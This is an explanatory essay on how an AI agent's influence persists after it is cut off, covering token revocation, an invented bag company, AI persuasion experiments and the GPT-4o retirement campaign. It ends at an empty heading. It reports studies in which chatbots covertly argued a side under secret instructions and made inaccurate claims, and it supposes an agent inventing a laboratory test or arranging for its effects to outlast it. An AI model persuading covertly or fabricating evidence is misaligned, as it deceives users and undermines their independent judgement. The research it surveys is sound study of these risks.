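# Influence that outlasts an AI agent: persuaded people, published content, reputations and commitments

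## What stops and what remains when an AI agent is cut off

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone with some independence, such as sending messages, publishing or buying. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and on whose behalf it acts. An operator can usually stop an agent quickly, but stopping it does not undo its past actions, some of which continue to have effects. People it persuaded keep their new opinions, pages it published stay online, and a supplier that accepted its order continues to fill that order.

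Developers build most current agents around a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model with tools attached, such as a memory, a web browser and control of a computer, which pursues a goal that the user has stated in ordinary language. The model reads the goal and the results so far and picks a next step. The software around it carries out that step and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats. An agent can therefore send an email or make a purchase itself, whereas a chatbot's answer has no effect until a person reads it and acts.

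Official definitions emphasize supervision. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US standards agency NIST, describes agents as systems that can decide and act towards complex goals with only light human supervision. The agency's current project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, keeps that definition but uses the term "SI agents", where "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence".

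### Credentials, and what revoking them stops

A language model cannot send an email by itself. It needs a mail service, which acts on a request only if the request includes a credential, such as a password, a secret key or, often, a token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a token as a string of characters that represents a permission the account's owner has granted. OAuth is a widely used standard for giving a program access to an account on another service. The owner signs in once and approves a list of permissions, the service issues a token, and the agent attaches that token to each request.

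*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, identifies this consent step as the main way agents get access to people's email, social media and financial data. It also notes that services often cannot tell an agent's requests from its user's, so people outside the company see the agent's posts as the company's own.

For purchases, *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which turns the user's permission into a signed mandate tied to the contents of the transaction and returns a receipt. Such a signed record still exists after the agent is gone, which is useful if the seller and the operator later disagree about an order.

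The cut-off is the moment an agent can no longer act because someone has revoked its credentials or switched off its model. Switching off the model stops the agent from choosing further steps. If only the credentials are revoked, the model may keep choosing steps, but no service will carry them out. Under OAuth, revocation starts with a message that identifies the token to the server that issued it. The server invalidates the token immediately, and later requests that use it fail.

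In practice, access may not end immediately. Lodderstedt and colleagues allow for a delay while the invalidation spreads across a service's machines. Some tokens are also self-contained, which means a service can check them without asking the issuer and may accept them after revocation. Designers can limit this by making such tokens short-lived and having the agent renew them with a second, longer-lasting token. Once the server invalidates the longer-lasting token, access ends when the current short-lived one expires. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies in five countries wrote, likewise recommends credentials that expire when the job is complete.

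Helper agents, which some agents can start to do parts of a task, are another gap. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme, VERA, in which an agent shared by several parties keeps its access as long as one independent chain of permission remains. Withdrawing a single grant would leave such a helper running. South therefore wants operators to delete the agent's identity from every connected system as well as revoke its current credentials. *Delegation Rights* (2026) adds that revocation should halt pending automated steps but leave the user's account in place. Keeping the account is sensible because the owner needs it, but any standing the account has built up then outlasts the agent.

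Even a flawless cut-off only prevents an agent from making further changes to the outside world; it does not undo the changes already made. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) distinguishes an agent's working context, which software can always roll back, from the agent's changes to the outside world, which software can roll back only in part.

### One o'clock

Holloway Bags is an invented company whose eight employees make bicycle bags from waxed cotton. For eight months, an agent has handled its publicity and purchasing. The agent can use the company's mailbox and website, a cycling forum account under the name Wren, and a purchasing account with a spending limit. Nothing has gone wrong, but the owner has found a cheaper service. At noon on a Tuesday, the owner revokes all the agent's access tokens and ends the subscription.

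Much of the agent's work stops immediately. A half-drafted reply to a customer never goes out, the haggling with a buckle maker breaks off, and a question somebody asks Wren on the forum at ten past twelve goes unanswered. But the agent had queued a post for half past twelve with a scheduling service that has its own permission to publish. Unless the owner clears the queue, the post appears half an hour after the agent was cut off.

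At one o'clock the following are still in force:

- The secretary of a cycling club, whom the agent persuaded last week that waxed cotton outlasts nylon, is recommending Holloway's bags to two members over lunch. Several other customers hold the same opinion for the same reason.
- Eleven buying and care guides are on the company's website. Two other sites have copied one of them, including its mistake about washing temperature.
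- The Wren account still displays eight months of helpful answers, and the forum's regulars still take its recommendations seriously. An employee who logs in after lunch will inherit that trust without having earned it.
- A mill that accepted an order at 11.40 for 600 metres of cloth, in Holloway's own shade of green, has begun to dye it.

The mill, the club secretary and the forum's regulars are third parties, meaning anyone who dealt with the agent and is neither its operator nor its developer. None of them has any reason to know that the agent was cut off at noon.

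### Residual influence

Residual influence is the difference between what people, institutions or other AI systems do after the cut-off and what they would have done had the agent never acted. In this case, that means comparing what happens from noon onwards with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing in the preceding eight months. Comparing the afternoon with the morning would instead show what the cut-off changed.

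The definition counts only what differs from what would have happened without the agent. Holloway needed cloth in any case. Suppose that without the agent the owner would have ordered 400 metres from another mill that same week. The residual influence of the order is then only the additional 200 metres, plus one mill's gain and the other's loss. Or suppose that the club secretary would have read the same thing about waxed cotton in a magazine next month. The belief may last for years, but the agent's influence on it ends next month, because the secretary would have held it by then anyway.

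The estimate of the agent's effect therefore depends heavily on what one assumes would have happened without it. If nobody would have written any guides, all eleven count as part of its effect. If the owner would have hired a freelancer to write much the same guides, most of their effect would have happened anyway, and the washing mistake may be the main difference the agent made. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which deals with insuring agents, addresses the same problem by having the contract specify the no-action alternative in advance, so that an operator cannot choose a flattering one later. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the agent, so researchers have to estimate it, for instance from similar people who never met the agent.

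Some of an agent's influence lasts only while the agent keeps working. Holloway's threads stayed near the top of the forum because Wren replied every day, and the buckle maker's discount depended on regular haggling. One hesitant customer needed reassurance every few days. This kind of influence begins to lapse at noon, so the cut-off deals with it reasonably well.

The guides stay available without such effort, because a web server delivers them whether or not their author still exists. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists separately the tasks an agent can resume, the credentials it retains and the environment it has changed. A cut-off ends the agent's tasks and access but leaves the changed environment as it is.

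Other people may also supply the effort. The secretary tells two members, who may tell others, and the opinion then no longer depends on the agent or even on the secretary. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) describes this possibility for whole populations, where a shift of opinion started by agents continues through contact among peers after the agents withdraw. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI systems could fail, points out that dependence within an institution may also sustain a process that no running model supports. At Holloway, for example, the bookkeeper copied the agent's rule for reordering thread into a spreadsheet in March and still follows it.

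### Degrees of "irrevocable"

The effects that remain after an agent is gone differ in whether they can be undone, though people tend to call them all irrevocable. Some fade by themselves, as when forum members forget a joke within days. Some can be reversed at a cost, as when a mill agrees to cancel an order for a fee. Others can't be undone at all, as when a secretary has already read the agent's email.

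Engineers who design agents have drawn up similar scales, mainly to decide which actions an agent may take alone. Zhai and colleagues call an action reversible if another action exactly undoes it, compensable if a further action can bring about an acceptable state, and irreversible if no remedy exists or the remedy costs too much. Creating a file is reversible, booking a ticket with a cancellation fee is compensable, and a settled payment is irreversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses a scale of five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover, and irreversible.

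They set three conditions for exact restoration. There must be a full record of the earlier state. Whoever restores it must already have the authority to do so without anyone else's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. Holloway could meet the first two conditions for its website with an ordinary backup and the right password, but it fails the third as soon as one visitor has read a guide. Residual influence works almost entirely through people and organisations that have seen or acted on something, so exact restoration is hardly ever possible, and the owner usually has to compensate or wait.

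The two scales classify a sent message differently. Zhai and colleagues treat a sent email as compensable, since the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi treat the deliberate delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even where the sender can delete the stored copy, because its readers still know what it said. These classifications address different questions, since a correction may well be good enough for the sender's purposes without undoing the disclosure. Both questions matter for influence on people, and only evidence can show how well a correction works on someone who believed the first message.

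Neither scale accounts for effects that fade on their own, because both classify an action by what someone could do about it rather than by what happens if everyone leaves it alone. The forum joke can't be taken back, but it will be gone by the weekend. The reordering rule could run for years, even though the bookkeeper could delete it in a minute.

Delay can also make reversal more expensive. At 11.45 the mill would probably have cancelled without charge. At one o'clock it has a vat of green dye, and by next week it may have turned away another customer to make room. Reversal can also cause new damage. Waghmare and Sufi give the example of restoring an old copy of a file, which erases what a colleague has since added. If Holloway deletes all eleven guides to remove one wrong temperature, its customers lose ten pages of sound advice.

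Reversing an agent's actions also depends on knowing what it did. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that carry information from one task to the next, counts standing commitments as part of the state these agents keep, and says that outside commitments must remain traceable to whatever authorised them. An owner who wipes the agent's memory, perhaps to protect privacy, may erase the only record of what it promised and to whom. Precautions therefore work better before an action than after it. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommends that operators classify an agent's actions in advance by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and that a person review those that are hard to reverse.

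### Lasting effects without a plan

An agent can have these lasting effects without intending them. The wrong washing temperature was a slip, but it will still ruin some bags long after noon. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that ordinary choices of design and organisation can produce persistence without any desire for self-preservation, and that one brief action can have lasting consequences. An agent could also, in principle, arrange for its effects to outlast it. The two cases may look the same from the outside, and an owner trying to fix the afternoon's problems has much the same work to do in either.

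Much lasting influence is harmless, and a fair amount is good. The correct guides will save more bags than the faulty one ruins, the mill wants the order, and an owner who pays for publicity wants it to keep working after the campaign ends. Human employees leave similar traces when they resign. Residual influence becomes a safety problem mainly when someone was relying on the cut-off to end a harm, such as a false rumour or a fraudulent offer, and the harm can continue without the agent.

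An AI agent that has been cut off can still influence the world through four channels. It may have changed people, who keep the beliefs and attachments it gave them and pass some of them on. It may have left content that readers, search engines and later AI systems still find. It may have built up a reputation, which belongs to an account or a name and can be used by whoever takes that over. And it may have made commitments, such as contracts and promises, that third parties have already begun to act on.

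## How far AI changes people's minds, and how long the change lasts

An hour after the cut-off, the secretary of the cycling club still believes that waxed cotton outlasts nylon. Several large experiments bear on whether the secretary will still believe it next spring. Most of them tested chatbots rather than agents with a mailbox, and studied political opinions rather than opinions about luggage. But each has something like a cut-off, because the persuasive conversation ends and the researchers later check what remains of its effect.

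### How a persuasion experiment works

A participant reads a policy proposal and rates their agreement with it from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns the participant to talk to a persuader, who argues for the proposal, or to join a control group, whose members might chat with an AI about something harmless. Afterwards everyone rates the proposal again. If both groups started with the same average rating, and the persuader's group ends at 58 and the control group at 50, the conversation had an effect of 8 percentage points (pp), where one point is one step on the scale.

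Ratings also change for reasons unrelated to the argument, such as second thoughts or a carelessly moved slider. Because people were randomly assigned to meet the persuader or not, these changes affect both groups about equally and cancel out in the comparison. The control group therefore stands in for what would have happened without the persuader. The result is only an average, so an effect of 8 points could mean that everyone moved by 8, or that one person in ten moved by 80 and the rest not at all.

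To measure how long the effect lasts, researchers contact both groups again weeks or months later and ask for a third rating. Retention is the share of the immediate effect they can still measure. It is harder to estimate than the immediate effect because some participants never reply and random variation in people's answers can hide a small remaining effect. Researchers therefore report a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data. If that range includes zero, the effect may have disappeared.

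### AI against human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with five groups of human persuaders. Participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text, typically for 14 minutes, and did not learn whether their partner was a person or a machine. The researchers tried to make most of the human groups strong persuaders. They found the best amateurs through a tournament with 1,154 entrants. They let 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, choose the proposals, and paid them to prepare. They then brought back 43 of the debaters for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

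| Human persuaders | Number | Effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's effect was about 13 points. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect larger than the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

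Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. A debater's reply was about 54 words long and took a minute and a half to arrive, while the AI's was 294 words long and began in under a second. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of factual claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the 13 combinations of persuader and experiment, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This is a correlation, and the restriction changed length and speed as well as the number of claims, so neither result shows how the claims persuade people. Each claim might add a little, or a large number of them might simply make the case look strong.

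An earlier and much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found the same link in three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. When the researchers varied the model's instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. A 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved readers by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model had an effect 3.6 points larger. A written message therefore has much of the effect of a conversation, even with no one there to answer questions.

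In the version of the study that *Science* accepted, 81% of claims were rated accurate overall, but telling a model to concentrate on information made it more persuasive and less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with that instruction and 78% without it. Making false claims did not in itself seem to help, since a model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one without that instruction. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had lied.

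### What remains months later

In September 2026 Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recontacted their participants, and 2,782 of those who had discussed policy rated the same proposals again after five to ten months (median ten). Among these participants, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

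Most of the change had faded, but some remained. The researchers calculated that the AI retained 14% of its effect and the humans 5%, but this difference is too uncertain to show that opinions formed with an AI last longer. Dividing the ends of the confidence intervals by the immediate effects gives a retention of very roughly 3 to 26% for the AI and 0 to 26% for the humans. The AI may have had a larger lasting effect simply because its immediate effect was larger. The researchers had not planned the follow-up when they preregistered the experiments, which leaves more room for choices made after the fact. However, they reused the original statistical models, and people from the AI and human groups returned for the follow-up at similar rates.

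The effect on behaviour also faded. In a further experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with an AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants another £1, and neither effect was detectable. But the charity kept the first gifts. Even brief persuasion can have lasting results if someone makes a payment or signs something before it fades.

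Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36% of GPT-4o's immediate effect on people's views remained after one month in one set of conversations and 42% in another. These estimates cover only people who answered both surveys, but they compare people GPT-4o tried to persuade with a control group each time, so they measure the effect of the conversations.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar figure of about one third, but with weaker support. Participants talked to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 US election, and rated the candidates again more than a month later. Each person's immediate change predicted their later change with a slope of 0.34, meaning that someone who had moved ten points tended to be 3.4 points from their starting place at the follow-up. The slope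 falls to 0.25 if the 16% who did not return are assumed to have reverted fully to their old opinion.

Such a slope, however, counts every lasting change, including those the chatbot did not cause. Comparing the two randomly formed groups avoids this problem, and it gave a retention of 26%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Lin and colleagues answer that the group comparison often misses small remaining effects. In their simulations it detected a remaining effect in 41% of cases, against 85% for the slope. They add that only about eight minutes separated the first two ratings, which left little time for anything else to change a person's mind. This defence is reasonable, but their vote-intention results show how noisy such follow-ups can be. At the follow-up, the effect on intending to vote for Harris was about 3 points, as large as on the day of the conversation, while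 the effect on intending to vote for Trump was practically zero.

A third source, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), reports a trial that measured the same people several times. Before their main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot on the researchers' own platform. The chatbot had secret instructions either to argue that social media benefits mental health or to give a balanced account. The effect was 0.17 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely people's answers spread) at the time, 0.10 after three weeks, between 0.06 and 0.08 from the fifth week to the eighth, and 0.03 after about nine weeks, when it was no longer distinguishable from zero.

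The results differed between the individual questions behind that average. Participants' support for banning under-16s from social media never detectably changed, but their belief that scientists agree about social media's harms fell and stayed about 0.1 SD lower until the eighth week. This is only one trial, and the researchers did not preregister it, but it suggests that a change in a factual belief can last even without a detectable change in the opinion that belief was supposed to support.

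| Study | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, trial on social media | 3 weeks | 58% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 1 month | 36 to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues | over 1 month | 34% by slope, 26% by group comparison (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Velez and colleagues, trial on social media | 9 weeks | 16% (not distinguishable from zero) |
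| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

Two smaller studies report more durable change, but both call for caution. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate, on a nine-point scale, the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. A chatbot then argued for a stricter or a more lenient judgement. When 47 of them returned two weeks later, the shift had apparently grown. Ratings of acts that the chatbot had excused fell from 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the conversation, and to 6.8 at the follow-up.

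But the difference between the last two figures is well within chance, so the study supports the view that the effect lasted two weeks, not that it grew. A further weakness is that the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, arguing for leniency when a rating was above five and for strictness when it was below. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people answer a second time, because they were partly due to chance. The comparison scenarios started near the middle on average, so their stable average is weak evidence against this explanation, but Teng and colleagues report additional analyses that exclude it. Choosing the direction of argument at random would have been a cleaner test.

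*Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a University of Waterloo thesis, has the longest of the earlier follow-ups. It tested an older model, GPT-3.5, on free trade and a legal market in kidneys, and measured attitudes after one, seven and eighteen weeks. At seven weeks, only storytelling, one of four styles of argument, still had an effect, but at eighteen weeks the study found a lasting change when all four styles were pooled. Both results could be true, because pooling makes small effects easier to detect. However, with four styles and several dates, one or two positive results can also occur by chance, and the large 2026 re-survey is a better guide to effects after several months.

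### The shape of the decay

The simplest model of fading is a constant rate, as in radioactive decay, where the same fraction of what remains disappears every month. The midpoint of the two one-month figures from the 2025 study is 39%. At a constant rate, the share remaining after *t* months would be 0.39 multiplied by itself *t* times:

retention(*t*) = 0.39^*t*

If the effect shrank to 39% of its size each month, about 0.008% of it (0.39^10) would remain after ten months. An initial effect of 12.9 points would have shrunk to about 0.001 points. The observed remainder was 1.9 points, or 14%.

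Uncertainty in the follow-up does not explain this gap. The bottom of the confidence interval, 0.4 points, is still 3% of the original effect. Some participants had waited only five months, but a constant rate of decay would leave just 0.9% of the effect even if everyone had waited only that long. For 14% to remain after ten months at a constant rate, the effect would have to shrink by about 18% a month. That would leave 82% after the first month, twice what the 2025 study found.

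Judging by these figures, the effect seems to fade quickly at first and then much more slowly. One possibility is that a fixed part of it never fades. If 14% is permanent, the other 86% would have to shrink by about 71% each month to match the one-month figure. Alternatively, the whole effect may keep fading at a slowing rate, losing about 27% of what remains each time the elapsed time doubles. This second pattern would arise naturally if most participants forget the conversation within weeks and a few build its conclusion into how they think about the subject.

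Under the plateau, some influence remains indefinitely, whereas under the slow tail it eventually fades away. The two patterns will be hard to tell apart. At twenty months, the plateau predicts that 14% of the initial effect remains, and the slow tail predicts about 10%. For an initial effect of 12.9 points, that is a difference of half a point, while the interval around the ten-month estimate was almost three points wide.

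This analysis combines estimates from different studies. The one-month estimate is for GPT-4o, with conversations that lasted nine minutes on average, while the ten-month estimate is for a set of mostly newer models, with somewhat longer conversations about other issues. More of the effect might persist at every stage with newer models. The social media trial did follow one group of people, but it can't show whether the decay slows, because its measurements over nine weeks fit a constant rate of decay about as well as a slowing one. A single experiment with follow-ups at one, three, six and twelve months would be more informative than any further curve-fitting.

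### Persuasion in ordinary use

All the large effects so far come from studies that paid people to discuss an assigned subject. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when people talk about whatever they like. They built a general-purpose assistant and gave registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota four weeks to get used to it, then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For the next eight weeks, the researchers secretly instructed one group's assistant to look for natural openings to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant. At the end, one of those two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

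Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (SD), which was barely statistically significant. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 SD. If opinions were normally distributed, a shift of 0.36 SD would move someone from the middle of the sample past about 14% of the others, and a shift of 0.034 SD would move them past about 1%. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation changed the result by 21 points and the covert campaign by 1 point, which was indistinguishable from zero.

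Part of the explanation is that the message seldom reached people. The researchers had chosen a subject that touches on work, money and AI, but the assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economic news item and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% of the group still never encountered it.

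Rarity is only part of the explanation. Among people who received the intended argument because of the covert instructions, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068 SD, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The passages about basic income typically ran to 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one, and a sentence or two in a reply about something else is a weak argument. The effect did not build up over time either, as weekly surveys found no detectable shift in any of the seven weeks they covered.

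Timing may also have mattered. The effect was 0.099 SD among users who had a conversation suited to the subject within a day of the final survey, and 0.059 SD among those who had one within a week. The comparison is only suggestive because users' choice of topics determined which group they fell into, but it is what one would expect if the effect of a passing remark wears off in days. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later to measure how long both effects lasted, but they dropped it because the covert effect was so small. It is therefore also unknown how much of the 0.36 SD effect lasted.

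The results of the two kinds of experiment are consistent. The open conversation moved people by about half a point on a five-point scale, equivalent to about 12 points on a 100-point scale, very close to the 13 in the contest with the debaters. Paid conversations show how an argument affects someone who hears it out, but not how many people would do so unpaid, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues call the critical bottleneck. The field experiment measures exposure and effect together under close to normal conditions, but for only one fairly obscure issue and one deliberately restrained set of instructions. Its participants also knew that they were in a study and might meet persuasive material. A company willing to be blunter could presumably persuade people more but lose some customers, since even the restrained version made users slightly more likely to call the assistant biased and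 less willing to keep using it.

The right figure for a particular agent depends mostly on whether its subject comes up by itself. People who write to Holloway Bags want to discuss bags, so its agent rarely had to wait for an opening, and in that respect its position was like the open conversation. But few customers will spend a quarter of an hour reading 300-word replies about cloth. An agent of this sort seems likely to have an effect somewhere between the two figures, and most of it would be gone within a couple of months. The total effect across a population would also depend on how many people such agents reach.

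### Undoing a change of mind

The easiest remedy is to wait. If the one-month figures are right, about 60% of the effect fades on its own in the first month. But waiting doesn't help people who have to vote or sign something next week, and some of the effect doesn't seem to fade.

Telling people afterwards that someone set out to persuade them does not fully undo the effect. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues debriefed all their participants at the end of the study, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later.

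Counter-argument should work better, since a good case for the opposite view can evidently sway people who already hold an opinion. In the field experiment's open conversation, the AI always argued against what the participant believed, and it moved supporters of basic income by 0.42 SD and opponents by 0.22 SD. Velez and colleagues also cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 SD on average. There is no obvious reason why a view that came from an agent should be harder to shift than one held for years.

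None of these experiments presented the opposing case to people who had already been persuaded, so the size of the correction needed can only be inferred. The estimate here assumes that effects add up and all fade in the same way. A conversation moves people by 12.9 points, and about 5 points remain a month later. An equally strong counter-conversation at that point would leave them nearly 8 points on the other side of where they would have been with neither conversation. The two would cancel only after many months, when the effect of each had faded to about 1.9 points. A correction strong enough to remove the lasting effect therefore overshoots at first. A correction by people instead of an AI may be too weak in the long run, since the human persuaders' effect had almost disappeared by the last survey.

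A larger practical problem is knowing whom to correct. The experiments measure a group's average shift, but they don't identify which members would have thought otherwise without the AI. An operator is worse off than the researchers because it has no control group and perhaps no record of the conversations. If Holloway's owner sent a letter arguing for nylon to everyone the agent had dealt with, it would also push people toward nylon who had never believed the agent or had preferred waxed cotton for thirty years.

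Removing an opinion that an agent led someone to hold would also be wrong in many cases, even if it could be done accurately. Suppose that waxed cotton does outlast nylon and that the agent explained why. The secretary considered the explanation, found it convincing and now has a true belief for a good reason. The reason is no worse for having come from a machine that no longer runs. People have a claim to keep opinions they reached by weighing evidence, and an operator who set out to remove such an opinion without offering new evidence would be doing what the agent is supposed to have done wrong. Switching off an agent withdraws its permission to act, but doesn't give anyone permission to change the minds of the people it talked to.

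The objection to this is that people are poor judges of whether their reasons were good. Participants in the 2026 experiments felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones, and someone who hears 37 claims in fifteen minutes can hardly have checked them. So when people sincerely say they thought it through, that is weak evidence that their reasons were sound. This creates a duty to correct the false claims, which an operator with a record of the conversations can find by checking each one, but it doesn't justify trying to reverse the conclusion people reached. If the agent argued covertly, people should also learn that it had instructions to take a side.

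At Holloway, that would mean writing to the customers who got the wrong washing temperature from the agent. If the agent had invented a laboratory test to support its case for waxed cotton, the owner should tell the secretary that the test never happened. The secretary might still recommend the bags, perhaps because the old one has lasted so well, and the owner would have nothing more to correct.

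## People who campaign for an AI system after its removal

In the persuasion experiments, most of the change in people's opinions faded within months. Some users of GPT-4o have stayed loyal for longer, and were still campaigning for the model eight months after OpenAI retired it from its chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o once before and restored it within days when users protested, so the influence a model leaves behind can sometimes reverse its removal.

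GPT-4o was closer to a chatbot than an agent, because ChatGPT's users mostly talked to it and seldom had it act for them. But their attachment grew out of long, regular conversation, which some agents also offer. For example, Holloway's forum account, Wren, answered the same people for eight months.

### Two removals

OpenAI released the model GPT-4o in May 2024. On 7 August 2025, it launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, complaints filled ChatGPT's forum on Reddit almost immediately, some of them about broken work routines. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of these users had needed more time to move creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

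On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company wrote that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, and that users could now choose warmer styles in newer models. Protests resumed, but this time OpenAI removed the model as scheduled.

Even then, several versions of GPT-4o remained available through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets developers' software send requests to a model. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reported that only the version made for chat would leave the API that month. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* said business and education customers could use the model until April in custom GPTs, which are assistants they tailor for themselves. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* set an October shutdown date for the oldest version, and two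 others are currently scheduled to run into 2027.

| Access to GPT-4o | Ends |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, individual users | 13 February 2026 |
| API, version made for chat | mid-February 2026 |
| Custom GPTs, business and education customers | 3 April 2026 |
| API, version of May 2024 | 23 October 2026 |
| API, versions of August and November 2024 | 14 January 2027 |

The remaining versions date from 2024, so they lack the changes OpenAI made to the chat version in spring 2025. After February, someone with a little technical skill could still use one of these older versions, but probably could not get the exact model they had talked to that summer.

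### The campaign after February 2026

*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), gives the fullest account of the later campaign for GPT-4o. On 28 February, about thirty people held a vigil with several hundred paper cranes outside OpenAI's San Francisco office. In late July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organisation asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that would let anyone with enough computing power run it without OpenAI. The coalition argued that OpenAI's own 2024 assessment had rated the model low-risk for cyber attacks, biological weapons and autonomy. If OpenAI was still undecided about publishing the weights, the coalition wanted at least a public promise not to delete the model.

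On 7 October, a campaigner who posts as BlueBeba published a plan for archiving retired models. BlueBeba asks for only the weights, not the training data or methods, and compares this to asking for a cooked dish without the recipe. Days earlier, BlueBeba had used GPT-4o for a live video conversation. According to QbitAI, OpenAI has not responded to the campaign's demands, which have become more modest. Users first asked for the model back, then for OpenAI to stop switching sensitive conversations to another model, then for the weights, and now for OpenAI not to destroy the weights.

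The largest petition had 23,930 signatures on 11 October 2026. QbitAI says it began in April 2025, four months before the first removal, so some users wanted a guarantee before they had lost anything. Most people signed before the retirement or within days of it. GovTech's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* counted 21,900 signatures in mid-February, and although the campaign was still active in October, only about 2,000 more people had signed by then.

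Petitions to release the weights drew far fewer people. One from early February had 472 signatures by October. Another, which describes GPT-4o as a lifeline for neurodivergent users, had 1,444 by 20 February, according to its organiser (Damore, 2026, *1,444 — Threshold Crossed*).

These numbers are small next to ChatGPT's audience. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) cites 190 million daily users for 2025, and 0.1% of that would be about 190,000 people a day. Campaigners also dispute what the percentage measures. Free users could not select GPT-4o, and paying users had to switch back to it by hand because ChatGPT kept moving them to GPT-5. The share among people who had the choice must therefore have been higher than 0.1%, though OpenAI has not published it.

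### Threats and machine-written messages

Reports that angry users threatened OpenAI's staff rest on poor evidence. TBPN Digest's *OpenAI's GPT-4o deprecation triggers user revolt* (2025), a machine-made summary of a technology talk show, says that employees received threatening messages, many of which looked AI-generated. It attributes this to Rune Kvist, described as an employee of another company, AIUC. The name may be a mishearing of "Roon", the pseudonym of an OpenAI researcher. Four days before the summary appeared, Roon posted publicly in the hope that GPT-4o would die soon, and later apologised for the wording, as VentureBeat reported. Hostile replies to such a post are plausible, but the summary alone can't establish that anyone made threats.

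A message that reads like ChatGPT also would not show that the model started it, since a person with their own complaint may ask a chatbot to phrase it. There is better evidence of people deliberately publishing a model's words on its behalf. MOTHERCODE's *WORDS FROM COMPANIONS THAT DIDN'T DESERVE TO DIE*, an online memorial, invited users to submit whatever their GPT-4o companion wanted to leave behind, including messages to OpenAI. The volume of protest is also well documented. Fortune (2026) quotes a host of the same talk show reporting thousands of chat messages about GPT-4o during a live interview with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

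### What the protesters wrote

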